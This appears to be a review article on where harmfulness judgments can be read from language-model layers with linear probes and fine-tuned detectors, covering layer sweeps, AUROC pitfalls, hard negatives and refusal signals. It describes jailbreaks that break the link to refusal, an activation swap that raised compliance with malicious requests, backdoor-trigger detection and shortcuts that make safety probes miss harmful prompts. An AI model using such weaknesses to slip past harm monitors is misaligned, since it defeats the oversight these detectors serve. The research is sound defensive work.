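# Where in a language model harmfulness judgments can be read out and relearned

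## Layers, probes and fine-tuning: what is being compared

Before a large language model produces the first word of a reply, it computes many intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. Some of these lists differ consistently enough between harmful requests, such as for help with a poisoning, and harmless ones, such as for help with a recipe, that a small classifier can learn to tell them apart. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models can still fail to refuse, and a classifier applied to these numbers offers a further check.

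The harmfulness detector that needs the least computation leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small classifier on numbers the model already computes. A second design needs more computation because it copies the model and retrains the copy's last few processing stages to detect harmfulness. A third needs the most because it retrains the entire copy. Comparing these designs requires some terms for how language models work and how to grade a detector.

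### How a prompt passes through a transformer

The models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four, according to *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks called layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its open models, reports that the 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Many experiments on harmfulness use models of about this size.

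A layer does two things. Its attention part moves information from one token position to another, and its feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give a formula for this which, in simpler notation and without some rescaling steps, reads

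h(k) = h(k−1) + A(k) + M(k)

Here h(k) is a token's vector after layer k, A(k) is what attention contributes and M(k) is what the feed-forward part contributes. By this formula, the vector after any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a channel through which the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. A judgment added at layer 12 may therefore still be readable at layer 25, so finding it at layer 25 is weak evidence about where the model formed it.

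Attention in these models lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token's state (its vector at a given layer) can therefore draw on the whole prompt, while the first token's state contains nothing about the rest of it. A summary of the prompt is also useful at the last position because the model computes the first token of its reply from there, in a single linear step from the top layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives both reasons for probing the last position. In a chat model, the prompt usually ends in template markers that open the assistant's turn. These markers are the same for every request, so any information about harm in their states must come from earlier in the prompt.

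Still, the model doesn't have to gather everything at the last token. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five kinds of detector on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise high-stakes situations. On real conversations, the two that used only the last token performed worst, and one that averaged its scores over every token performed best. A last-token detector performed best for sycophancy, where the revealing word is usually at the end of the reply.

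### Linear probes and the layer sweep

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier one can put on such a state:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector h is the model's state at one layer and one token position. The probe's vector w holds one weight for each entry of h; w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and b is an offset. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the sum z = w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1, so p can represent the probability that the request is harmful. A researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, stores the states, and adjusts w and b until p is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The model itself does not change. Some researchers skip the fitting and set w to the average harmful state minus the average harmless state.

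Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers that take measurements at many points in a system without interfering with it.

A probe scores a state along one direction, w, in a space of 4,096 dimensions and ignores the rest. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a state can move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score.

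In a layer sweep, the researcher trains one probe per layer and scores each on held-out prompts, which were not used in training, to see how readability changes with depth. Bajwa and Poesio swept all 32 layers of their model this way and found deception easiest to read at layer 12, sycophancy at 19 and high stakes at 20. These layers are only approximate locations. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 separated the classes almost perfectly. When Tsatsos swept the base version of the same Llama model for harmful requests, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts were held out. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training prompts, which avoids the slight overestimate that comes from picking the best of 32 probes by their test scores.

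### Retraining some layers, or all of them

Fine-tuning is further training of a model's own weights. Developers first produce a base model by training a network to predict the next token in text, using about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. They then fine-tune the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. Fine-tuning can also turn a copy of the model into a classifier by training it on labelled requests to output a verdict instead of a reply.

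Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of the copy. Partial fine-tuning adjusts some layers, usually the last ones, and keeps the others fixed, or frozen. Alain and Bengio summarise an old argument for this from image recognition, which is that early layers learn general features that suit many tasks, late layers specialise, and the transition spreads over several layers. A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify requests or replies as harmful or harmless. One example is Llama Guard 3, which Meta released with Llama 3.

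A probe on layer 20 and a partial fine-tuning of layers 21 to 32 both start from the same hidden states, the outputs of layer 20. The probe computes one weighted sum of the entries in a single token's state. The retrained layers can combine the states across tokens and in non-linear ways before the model produces a judgment. Full fine-tuning also changes the states at layer 20.

The designs differ enormously in the number of values they train. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a linear probe has 4,096 weights and one offset, 4,097 in all. A single layer has about 218 million:

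- Attention uses two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and two narrower ones of 4,096 × 1,024, together 41.9 million numbers.
- The feed-forward part uses three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, another 176.2 million.

Thirty-two such layers have just under 7 billion parameters. The tables that convert tokens into vectors and back add about 1.05 billion, bringing the total to the 8.03 billion listed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Retraining even one layer means adjusting about 53,000 times as many parameters as fitting a linear probe. Some probes are larger, such as those in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which have 12.6 million parameters, but this is still less than 0.2% of the number in the frozen Llama model they are attached to.

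The methods follow the same order in how much compute they need to run. A probe reuses states that the model computes while it answers, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) notes, so it adds almost no compute. Retrained layers have to run in addition to the original ones. A fully retrained classifier of the same size as the model roughly doubles the compute needed to read each prompt, unless a detector that needs less compute screens the traffic first.

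### Scores, thresholds and a uniform shift

Before the sigmoid, a probe outputs a score, z = w·h + b. To use the probe as a detector, someone picks a threshold and flags every request that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the detector flags.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, which can hide a serious failure. Take four harmful and four harmless prompts, a threshold of 0, and a change that lowers every score by 3.5:

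| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful prompts | 3.0, 2.2, 1.4, 0.8 | −0.5, −1.3, −2.1, −2.7 |
| Scores of harmless prompts | −0.6, −1.1, −1.9, −2.5 | −4.1, −4.6, −5.4, −6.0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful prompts caught at threshold 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The harmful prompt still scores higher in all 16 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 1, yet the detector flags none of the harmful prompts. Moving the threshold to −3.5 would fix this completely, but someone would first have to notice the problem and then find the new threshold using fresh labelled examples. If every score had risen by 3 instead, the AUROC would still be 1, but the detector would have flagged every harmless prompt.

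A new prompt format or further training would cause such a shift if it added the same vector c to every state. The score would become w·(h + c) + b, which is the old score plus the constant w·c.

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a collection whose safe and unsafe questions share alarming words (killing a Python process, killing a person), and set the threshold to catch 90% of its unsafe prompts. On toxic prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, the same threshold caught between 19% and 34%, depending on the model. The scores had not simply shifted, because the ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. Still, a reader who saw only an AUROC of 0.84 could not tell that a probe set to catch 90% of unsafe prompts now missed most of them.

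A false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. If 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, a rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, or ten for every harmful request. Plain AUROC gives very low false positive rates hardly any weight, which is why there are variants such as the log-space AUROC that Anthropic's researchers use.

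### Reading, training and the model's own behaviour

A layer sweep gives direct evidence only about whether a judgment can be read from the states at a given layer. Two related questions each need their own evidence. The first is whether freezing the model up to that layer and retraining everything above it can produce a good classifier. The second is whether the model's own behaviour, including its refusals, depends on that layer.

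If a linear probe succeeds at some layer, retraining the layers above it can in principle produce a classifier that does at least as well. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the retrained layers could learn to add nothing, and a linear output at the top could then do exactly what the probe does. Whether training finds a solution that good from a limited set of examples has to be tested, because each layer has 218 million parameters, enough to fit quirks of the training set.

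A failed probe does not rule out a good classifier. Alain and Bengio observe that later layers cannot add information about the input and can only rearrange what earlier layers pass on. Yet in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error of their probes fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output, so the early layers already held the information in a form that a linear probe could not use. In transformers, the relevant information may also be at another token position, where a retrained attention layer can retrieve it but a last-token probe cannot.

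The gap between what a probe can read and what the model does causes trouble most often. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe that reads truth from the model's states. They split the states into thousands of features and removed small groups of them to see whether the answers changed. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and, by a separate measure, to the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the order stayed the same but the first two figures became 12% and 8.5%, so the original figures probably overstate the difference.

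Depth can mislead in the same way, because the layer where a concept is most readable may not be the one where intervening has the most effect. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found emotions most readable in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, sound and images. Adding a "joy" direction there made the model's text no more joyful than adding a random direction did. This is perhaps unsurprising, since no later layer remained to act on the change. Adding the same direction at four earlier layers together had about 26 times the effect, but that compares four layers with one. Adding it at a single earlier layer had about seven times the effect, with a wide margin of error. Bajwa and Poesio likewise read high stakes best at layer 20, but intervening at layers 6 to 10 had the strongest effect on the model's yes-or-no judgment of a conversation.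 For deception, the best layers for reading and intervening overlapped.

Interventions can also be inconclusive. Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers erase a judgment from one layer and the behaviour stays the same, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. They recommend treating a probe result as a hypothesis about the mechanism and testing it by intervening.

A detector can work without identifying the mechanism behind the behaviour it detects. Barez and colleagues describe models with a deliberately planted trigger for bad behaviour, in which a simple probe picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, even though its direction came from a generic question about doing something dangerous. Freezing layers to protect refusals, however, relies on those layers controlling what the model does, and a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

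## Layer-by-layer probes on easy and hard prompts

Researchers running layer sweeps have found the best layer for reading harmfulness anywhere from the first few layers of a model to the last. In a 2024 experiment, simple classifiers separated malicious from normal prompts almost perfectly after a handful of layers. In a September 2026 experiment, the best layer moved from the early or middle part of the model to the later part when the harmless prompts sounded dangerous. Some of the disagreement arises because harder distinctions take more layers to compute, but much also depends on which shortcuts a classifier can use on the easy prompts.

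### Malicious prompts in the first few layers

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, studied base and chat versions of open models from five families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took malicious prompts from the public collections AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones. They sampled 500 prompts, held out 30% for testing, and trained two classifiers on the last token's state at every layer. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a probe that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. The other was a small neural network with 100 hidden units.

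Probe accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within a few more. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave nearly the same results as aligned ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and apply them early in processing a prompt.

A three-way version of the test added jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Guessing would give about 33%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the SVM reached 85% after the first layer and 98% after the third. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it reached 72% after the first layer and 97% after the sixth. The small neural network scored at least 97% after the first layer on every model. The gap was widest on version 0.2 of Mistral-7B, where the SVM scored 32% after one layer and the network 97%. A slightly more flexible classifier can therefore make the prompt types appear separable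 several layers earlier.

To see what the middle layers add, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final linear step to an intermediate state and lists the tokens it would produce. The earliest layers gave meaningless tokens. From about layer 16 to layer 24 of a 32-layer chat model, normal prompts gave tokens such as "sure" and "glad", and malicious ones gave tokens such as "sorry" and "cannot". The last layers then turned these into the opening of a reply. Zhou and colleagues call the middle-layer tokens emotions, though most are the first words of an acceptance or a refusal. Base models gave formatting tokens such as "answer" for both kinds of prompt. On this account, the model learns during pretraining to distinguish the two kinds of prompt in its early layers, alignment associates that distinction with refusal in the middle layers, and jailbreaks disrupt that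 association. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) similarly reports that early attention already carries information about harmfulness, and that the feed-forward contribution to refusal words is more concentrated in late layers after post-training.

Zhou and colleagues measured how uniform the middle-layer tokens were with a score

C = (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅) / 5N

N is the number of malicious prompts. For each of the layer's five most common tokens, f is the number of prompts that have that token among their own top five. C would be 1 if every prompt gave the same five tokens. Across seven chat models, a higher C was correlated with fewer successful jailbreaks (−0.81) and, more weakly, with less compliance with plain malicious requests (−0.52). Three of the seven were Llama models with very low jailbreak rates, so a difference between model families could produce much of the jailbreak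 correlation.

An intervention gives better evidence. The team replaced the last token's state at layer 23 with the average state from five normal prompts, but only while the model produced the first token of its reply. The share of malicious requests that Vicuna-7B completed rose from 11% to 79%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it rose from 0.2% to 24%, but in Llama-2-7B-chat only from 0% to 2%. The last token's state at that layer clearly influences whether some models refuse. However, the swap replaces the whole state, including any information about the topic, so it doesn't isolate a judgment of harm.

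The case for an ethical concept in the early layers is weaker. Zhou and colleagues argue that their classifiers cannot overfit because they did no better than chance on the token embeddings, before the first layer. But in chat format the last token is a template marker with the same embedding for every prompt, so no classifier could beat chance on it. Zhou and colleagues also trained the same classifiers to tell GPT-4's normal prompts from Claude's. Averaged over layers, accuracy was between 94% and 97%, about as high as for malicious against normal prompts. Claude's prompts were longer (13.9 tokens on average against 9.8), but Zhou and colleagues could not establish whether that was why. All the normal prompts in the main test came from these two models and all the malicious ones from elsewhere, so a classifier could have scored 95% by recognising the source.

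### Hard negatives and the move to later layers

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran the same sweep on an easy and a hard set of prompts, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy set paired AdvBench with everyday instructions from Alpaca. The hard set came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions sound alike. (They call the 200 harmful XSTest prompts safe requests, apparently by mistake, since these are the collection's unsafe contrasts.) They fitted a linear probe to the last token's state at each layer, using only English prompts. They then picked the layer with the highest AUROC in cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the prompts and testing on the rest.

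| Model | Prompts | Best layer | AUROC in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | Easy | 13 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | Hard | 23 | 0.997 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B (32 layers) | Easy | 3 | 1.000 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B (32 layers) | Hard | 20 | 0.998 |

Balani and Panda take the later peak as a sign that a real concept needs more computation than a surface cue. But when the best AUROC is 1.000, many layers may be nearly tied, and a difference in the third decimal place can decide which is best. They report the best layers without the layer-by-layer curves, so the hard prompts may be almost as readable at layer 13 as at layer 23. The English scores are also higher than expected for XSTest, where Tsatsos's probes on other models had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93. If Balani and Panda split the prompts at random, closely related questions could have ended up in both the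 training and test sets, which would raise the scores.

The choice of prompts mattered far more in other languages. Balani and Panda machine-translated both sets into nine languages and applied the English probe without retraining it. With easy negatives, the AUROC on Qwen was at least 0.977 in every language. With hard negatives, it was 0.993 in French and 0.931 in Hindi but fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, which is barely better than guessing. The table gives the average drop in AUROC from easy to hard prompts, grouped by how much training text each language has.

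| Languages | Loss on Qwen | Loss on Aya |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| High-resource: French, Spanish, Mandarin | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Mid-resource: Hindi, Vietnamese, Arabic | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| Low-resource: Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | 0.276 | 0.251 |

Poor translation may be one cause. Balani and Panda checked this by translating the hard prompts back into English and measuring their overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100, but on Qwen, Telugu lost 0.208, while Arabic lost 0.039 and Vietnamese lost 0.019. The tokenizer may also contribute, since it breaks Telugu into about eight tokens for every English word. When Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality and token count, resource level was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the loss, so nine languages are too few to separate the causes.

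Two other problems affect the size of the loss. XSTest's safe prompts often depend on an English double meaning, as in "killing" a process, and a translation that loses it can make a safe question unsafe without changing the overlap much. Also, the easy score on Qwen comes from layer 13 and the hard score from layer 23, so the comparison mixes prompt difficulty with layer depth. An English probe might transfer less well at layer 23 regardless of the prompts. Testing both sets at both layers would show how much of the loss comes from difficulty and how much from depth.

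### Late peaks for self-harm and jailbreaks

Probes on social media posts peaked even later. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) probed four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters for signs that a post's writer was at risk of self-harm. They used 400 posts from the X-Sensitive collection and 600 from SH-Detection. The probes worked best at 93% to 97% of the model's depth, which was the last layer in six of eight cases and the second-to-last in the other two. AUROC was 0.70 to 0.82 on X-Sensitive and 0.92 to 0.97 on SH-Detection.

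For posts about self-harm, the probe has to recognise distress rather than a request for harmful help. This shows in its mistakes on X-Sensitive, where it missed figurative posts and flagged mental health campaigns and accounts of other people's crises. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also found that the direction from the average control post to the average self-harm post changes with depth. Directions in neighbouring layers were similar, with cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Between the first and last thirds of a model, the average cosine was only 0.14 to 0.38, so a probe fitted to an early layer would not work on a late one.

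To build *NeuroBreak*, a system for visualising how jailbreaks work, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on 3,600 prompts from a version of SALAD-Bench that combines its requests with jailbreak attacks. The probes' accuracy on 400 other prompts rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. In a case study on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, successful and failed jailbreaks looked alike in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, where the analyst picked out layer 11 as a decision point.

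Zhou and colleagues' classifiers recognised jailbreaks within a few layers, but they could use the format of the prompts. Their jailbreaks were a separate class, built with three attack methods that each leave a recognisable format. When every prompt contains an attack, the format no longer reveals the label. The labels may also differ. NeuroBreak's plots contrast successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and if its probes learned from the same labels, they were partly predicting the model's response, which probably becomes readable later than the content of the request.

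### Words, phrasing and punctuation

A probe trained to separate AdvBench from Alpaca can succeed by using any difference between the two collections, whether or not it concerns harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so checking the last character separates the collections almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before probing. Balani and Panda checked length and found that token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on the hard one, but they report no check on punctuation. If they left the full stops in, attention would only need to carry the last character of the request forward to the last token to produce Aya's perfect score at layer 3.

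Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the broader objection that probes recognise wording instead of harm. They trained SVMs on the last token's state in the last layer of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The SVMs were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training collections. Naive Bayes classifiers trained on the same data, using only counts of words and short word sequences and no language model, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

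New collections exposed the weakness. The probes in the table learned from Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, a collection of harmful prompts.

| Model | Training collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% | 81.4% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
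| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught under 1% of the prompts in either harmful collection, while guessing would have caught half. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions. The probe may have learned to classify questions as malicious and instructions as harmless.

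These figures overstate how much information is missing. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share caught at one threshold, which a downward shift in scores can cut to zero without changing the ranking. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking instead. They left each of 13 collections out of training in turn and read three models at about two thirds of their depth. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench was about 0.81, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also cite earlier work by Fomin in which leaving out a whole collection lowered the AUROC by 8 to 16 percentage points compared with ordinary cross-validation, a serious loss but a much smaller one than the drop in accuracy suggests.

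Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping its form, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged about 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probe flagged only 4%, so phrasing evidently matters a great deal. But the rephrasing test used only harmless prompts, so a probe that labeled every unfamiliar phrasing harmless would do just as well on it. Individual words also mattered, as the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

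Wang and colleagues compared detectors at the first, middle and last layers and found that all were poor, with the first layer consistently the worst. They concluded that depth made little difference, though it had a modest effect. With AdvBench as the new collection, the detectors for Llama-3.1-8B caught 23% of the prompts at the first layer, 32% at the middle layer and 42% at the last. On Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-14B, the first layer was the worst by about 14 points, and the middle layer was the best.

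The models themselves did much better when instructed to classify the prompts. Three of them labelled between 96.5% and 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, and almost all of Alpaca and Dolly. David and Fomin elicit this judgment by adding a short classification instruction after the user's prompt, and they place the probe at the end of that instruction. On Llama this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points. Asking for a choice between "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, raised it by 3.6, so the gain did not come from alarming words in the instruction. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

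### Tests that could answer the objection

Showing that a probe detects more than word counts requires prompts on which word counts fail and the probe still succeeds. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, wrote one such test with the help of language models and reviewed it by hand. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Schwarz set each probe's direction to the average harmful state minus the average harmless state, using 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca with the final punctuation removed. Across five models, the probes' AUROC was 0.996–0.999 for other AdvBench prompts against safe XSTest prompts, but 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. Text-only classifiers trained on the same 200 prompts fell from 0.976–0.987 to 0.535–0.567, close to guessing. The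 probes had therefore picked up something that word counts had not, though much less than one would expect from their scores on the easier test.

Differences between topics appear to explain most of the drop. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores varied so much from topic to topic that a single threshold worked badly. At the thresholds set on the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. They flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so a probe with a low false positive rate on XSTest can still raise many false alarms on legitimate work with dangerous material.

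Training the probes on the matched pairs themselves raised the AUROC on held-out pairs to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models tested, so the distinction could be read out of the models. However, a classifier using only word counts reached 0.955 after the same training. Even carefully matched requests have to name different actions, and a classifier can learn the words for those actions. The high score after retraining is therefore weaker evidence against the objection than the lower score before it.

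*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) avoids this problem by holding out whole phrasings, though it studies what a speaker wants from a conversation, not harm. Its probes were trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on an eighth whose words did not appear in the training pairs. Word counts scored 0.48, no better than chance, while the probes' accuracy rose with depth, peaked at layer 24 and stayed at 0.98 or above up to layer 36. A harmfulness test of this kind would hold out both the words and the topics.

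Probes at deeper layers seem better able to detect harmfulness rather than just topic. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a probe at layer 8 with one at layer 16. The layer-8 probe had mainly learned to recognise subject matter. It separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless prompts with only 0.643. The layer-16 probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933.

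### When the separation appears during pretraining

If base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts, this separation must arise during pretraining or before it. Maruyama and Pace checked this on 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. They describe the work as exploratory, and a LessWrong filter automatically rejected it. At layer 15, the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless prompts separated BeaverTails from Alpaca with an AUROC of about 0.9 near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. Even a random network turns different words into different vectors, which is enough to separate the two collections if they use different vocabulary.

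When a language model reworded the test prompts, the AUROC early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. On harmful prompts paired with the innocent versions made by Wang and colleagues, it started at about 0.5 to 0.7 and rose with training. A high score from a base model therefore doesn't prove that the model learned an ethical concept in pretraining, unless an untrained network does much worse on the same prompts. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a high score was enough.

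*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives better evidence that some moral meaning does develop in pretraining. The experiment tested probes on short sentences about moral and immoral acts, using 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B. After 1,000 steps, probes could distinguish sentences with a morally loaded verb ("betrayed") from sentences with a neutral one ("greeted"). Other pairs took longer to distinguish because their meaning depended on context. For example, lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him share a verb, and neither "protect" nor "humiliate" is a strongly moral word on its own. Probes averaged 70% accuracy on these pairs after about 5,000 steps.

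In the strongest test, the probe was trained on three kinds of contextual pair and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of their contrasting words. Accuracy rose from 55% at the start to about 82% by step 9,000, then levelled off. At that step the model had seen roughly 19 billion tokens, under 1% of the 2.2 trillion used for the finished version. In the finished model, accuracy was 85%, compared with 60% for word counts. The layers where the probe was most accurate settled at 8 to 10 out of 16.

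Earlier work fits this timing. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) reports probes of 360 pretraining checkpoints on five subjects, including toxic language. Probes on the middle layers separated the classes well, and accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated. Later alignment changes this separation little. Llorente-Saguer compared base models, instruction-tuned models and versions with refusals removed, and found that AUROC differed by at most 0.013 within a model family.

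Together these results make it plausible that models learn a contextual moral distinction early, but they come from moral sentences rather than requests for help. For harmful requests, the closest test uses Maruyama and Pace's innocent rewrites, but individual words could still distinguish these from the harmful requests.

### How much difficulty explains

Balani and Panda provide the clearest evidence that prompt difficulty affects which layer works best. They kept the model, token position and classifier the same, and in both models probe accuracy peaked at a later layer on harder prompts. The layer-8 probe that recognised topic better than harm also supports this, as does the first layer's poor performance on new collections. Zhou and colleagues used prompts that a classifier could separate by source, so we would expect about the same success in the first layers even if those layers represented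 nothing about harm.

However, difficulty does not explain why the best layer is as late as 23 of 28. Schwarz's retrained probes separated matched pairs almost perfectly near the middle of the network, at the 13th layer of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and the 15th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The contextual moral distinctions in OLMo were also most readable around the middle. For a detector on frozen layers, the evidence favours starting around the middle or later, but does not show that starting in the last quarter is necessary.

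The self-harm study gives a further reason for doubt. X-Sensitive was much harder than SH-Detection, with an AUROC around 0.15 lower for most models. The probes still performed best at or next to the last layer on both, so something other than difficulty explains why the best layer was so late.

Token position is one possible explanation for the differences in which layer works best. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros read the last token of a post, which may be any word or punctuation mark, while Balani and Panda read a template marker at which the model is about to reply. Schwarz took the highest value of each vector entry across all tokens. On AdvBench and Alpaca, the same easy collections that Balani and Panda used, Schwarz's method worked best at the 20th layer of a modified Qwen2.5-7B, compared with layer 13 for Balani and Panda. Across Schwarz's five models, the best layer for these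 easy prompts ranged from about a third to three quarters of the way up the model.

The results also depend on how the states are scored. In small Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer found that scores based on distance along the harm direction had an AUROC below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, while scores based on the state's angle, which ignore its length, stayed above 0.95 throughout. In the self-harm study, the two class averages in Llama-3.2-3B were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class at layer 14, but the trained probe kept improving until layer 27.

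The size of the states may also have favoured late layers. Reblitz-Richardson found that states grow about eightfold from the early to the late layers of OLMo-2 1B. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not rescale the states, and their training method penalised large weights equally at every layer. A probe on larger states can produce the same score with smaller weights, so the penalty restricts late probes less than early ones. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), harmful prompts moved steadily further along a harm direction from layer 8 to layer 32, but without rescaling, part of that rise could come from the same growth in the states.

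Model size is a possible but untested explanation, since the self-harm models had at most 4 billion parameters and most of the other sweeps used models with 7 billion or more. It would be easier to settle how difficulty relates to depth. If Balani and Panda published the AUROC at every layer for both sets of prompts, with the final punctuation removed, the results would show whether the hard distinction emerges at layer 23 or is already readable at layer 13.

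## Harmfulness and refusal at different positions in the prompt

Most layer sweeps read the model's state at the very end of the prompt, just before a chat model starts its reply. A high probe score there is ambiguous because aligned models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe that only predicts refusal can score almost as well as one that detects harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals inside the model, each clearest at a different token.

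### Two tokens and four kinds of request

Zhao and colleagues compare the model's state at the request's last token, usually a word or punctuation mark that the user typed, with its state at the prompt's last token, which is the last of the chat template's closing tokens. Both positions can attend to the whole request. They looked at the closing tokens because instruction-tuned models refused significantly fewer harmful requests when these tokens were removed. This suggests that, in some cases, refusal forms only after the request has ended.

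To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues sorted requests without jailbreak wording into four groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmless ones that it refused, and harmful ones that it accepted. The first two groups, in which the model behaves as intended, define two clusters of the model's internal states at each layer. In the other two groups, harmfulness and refusal don't coincide, so the researchers tested which cluster the states from each of these groups were closer to.

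| Group | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

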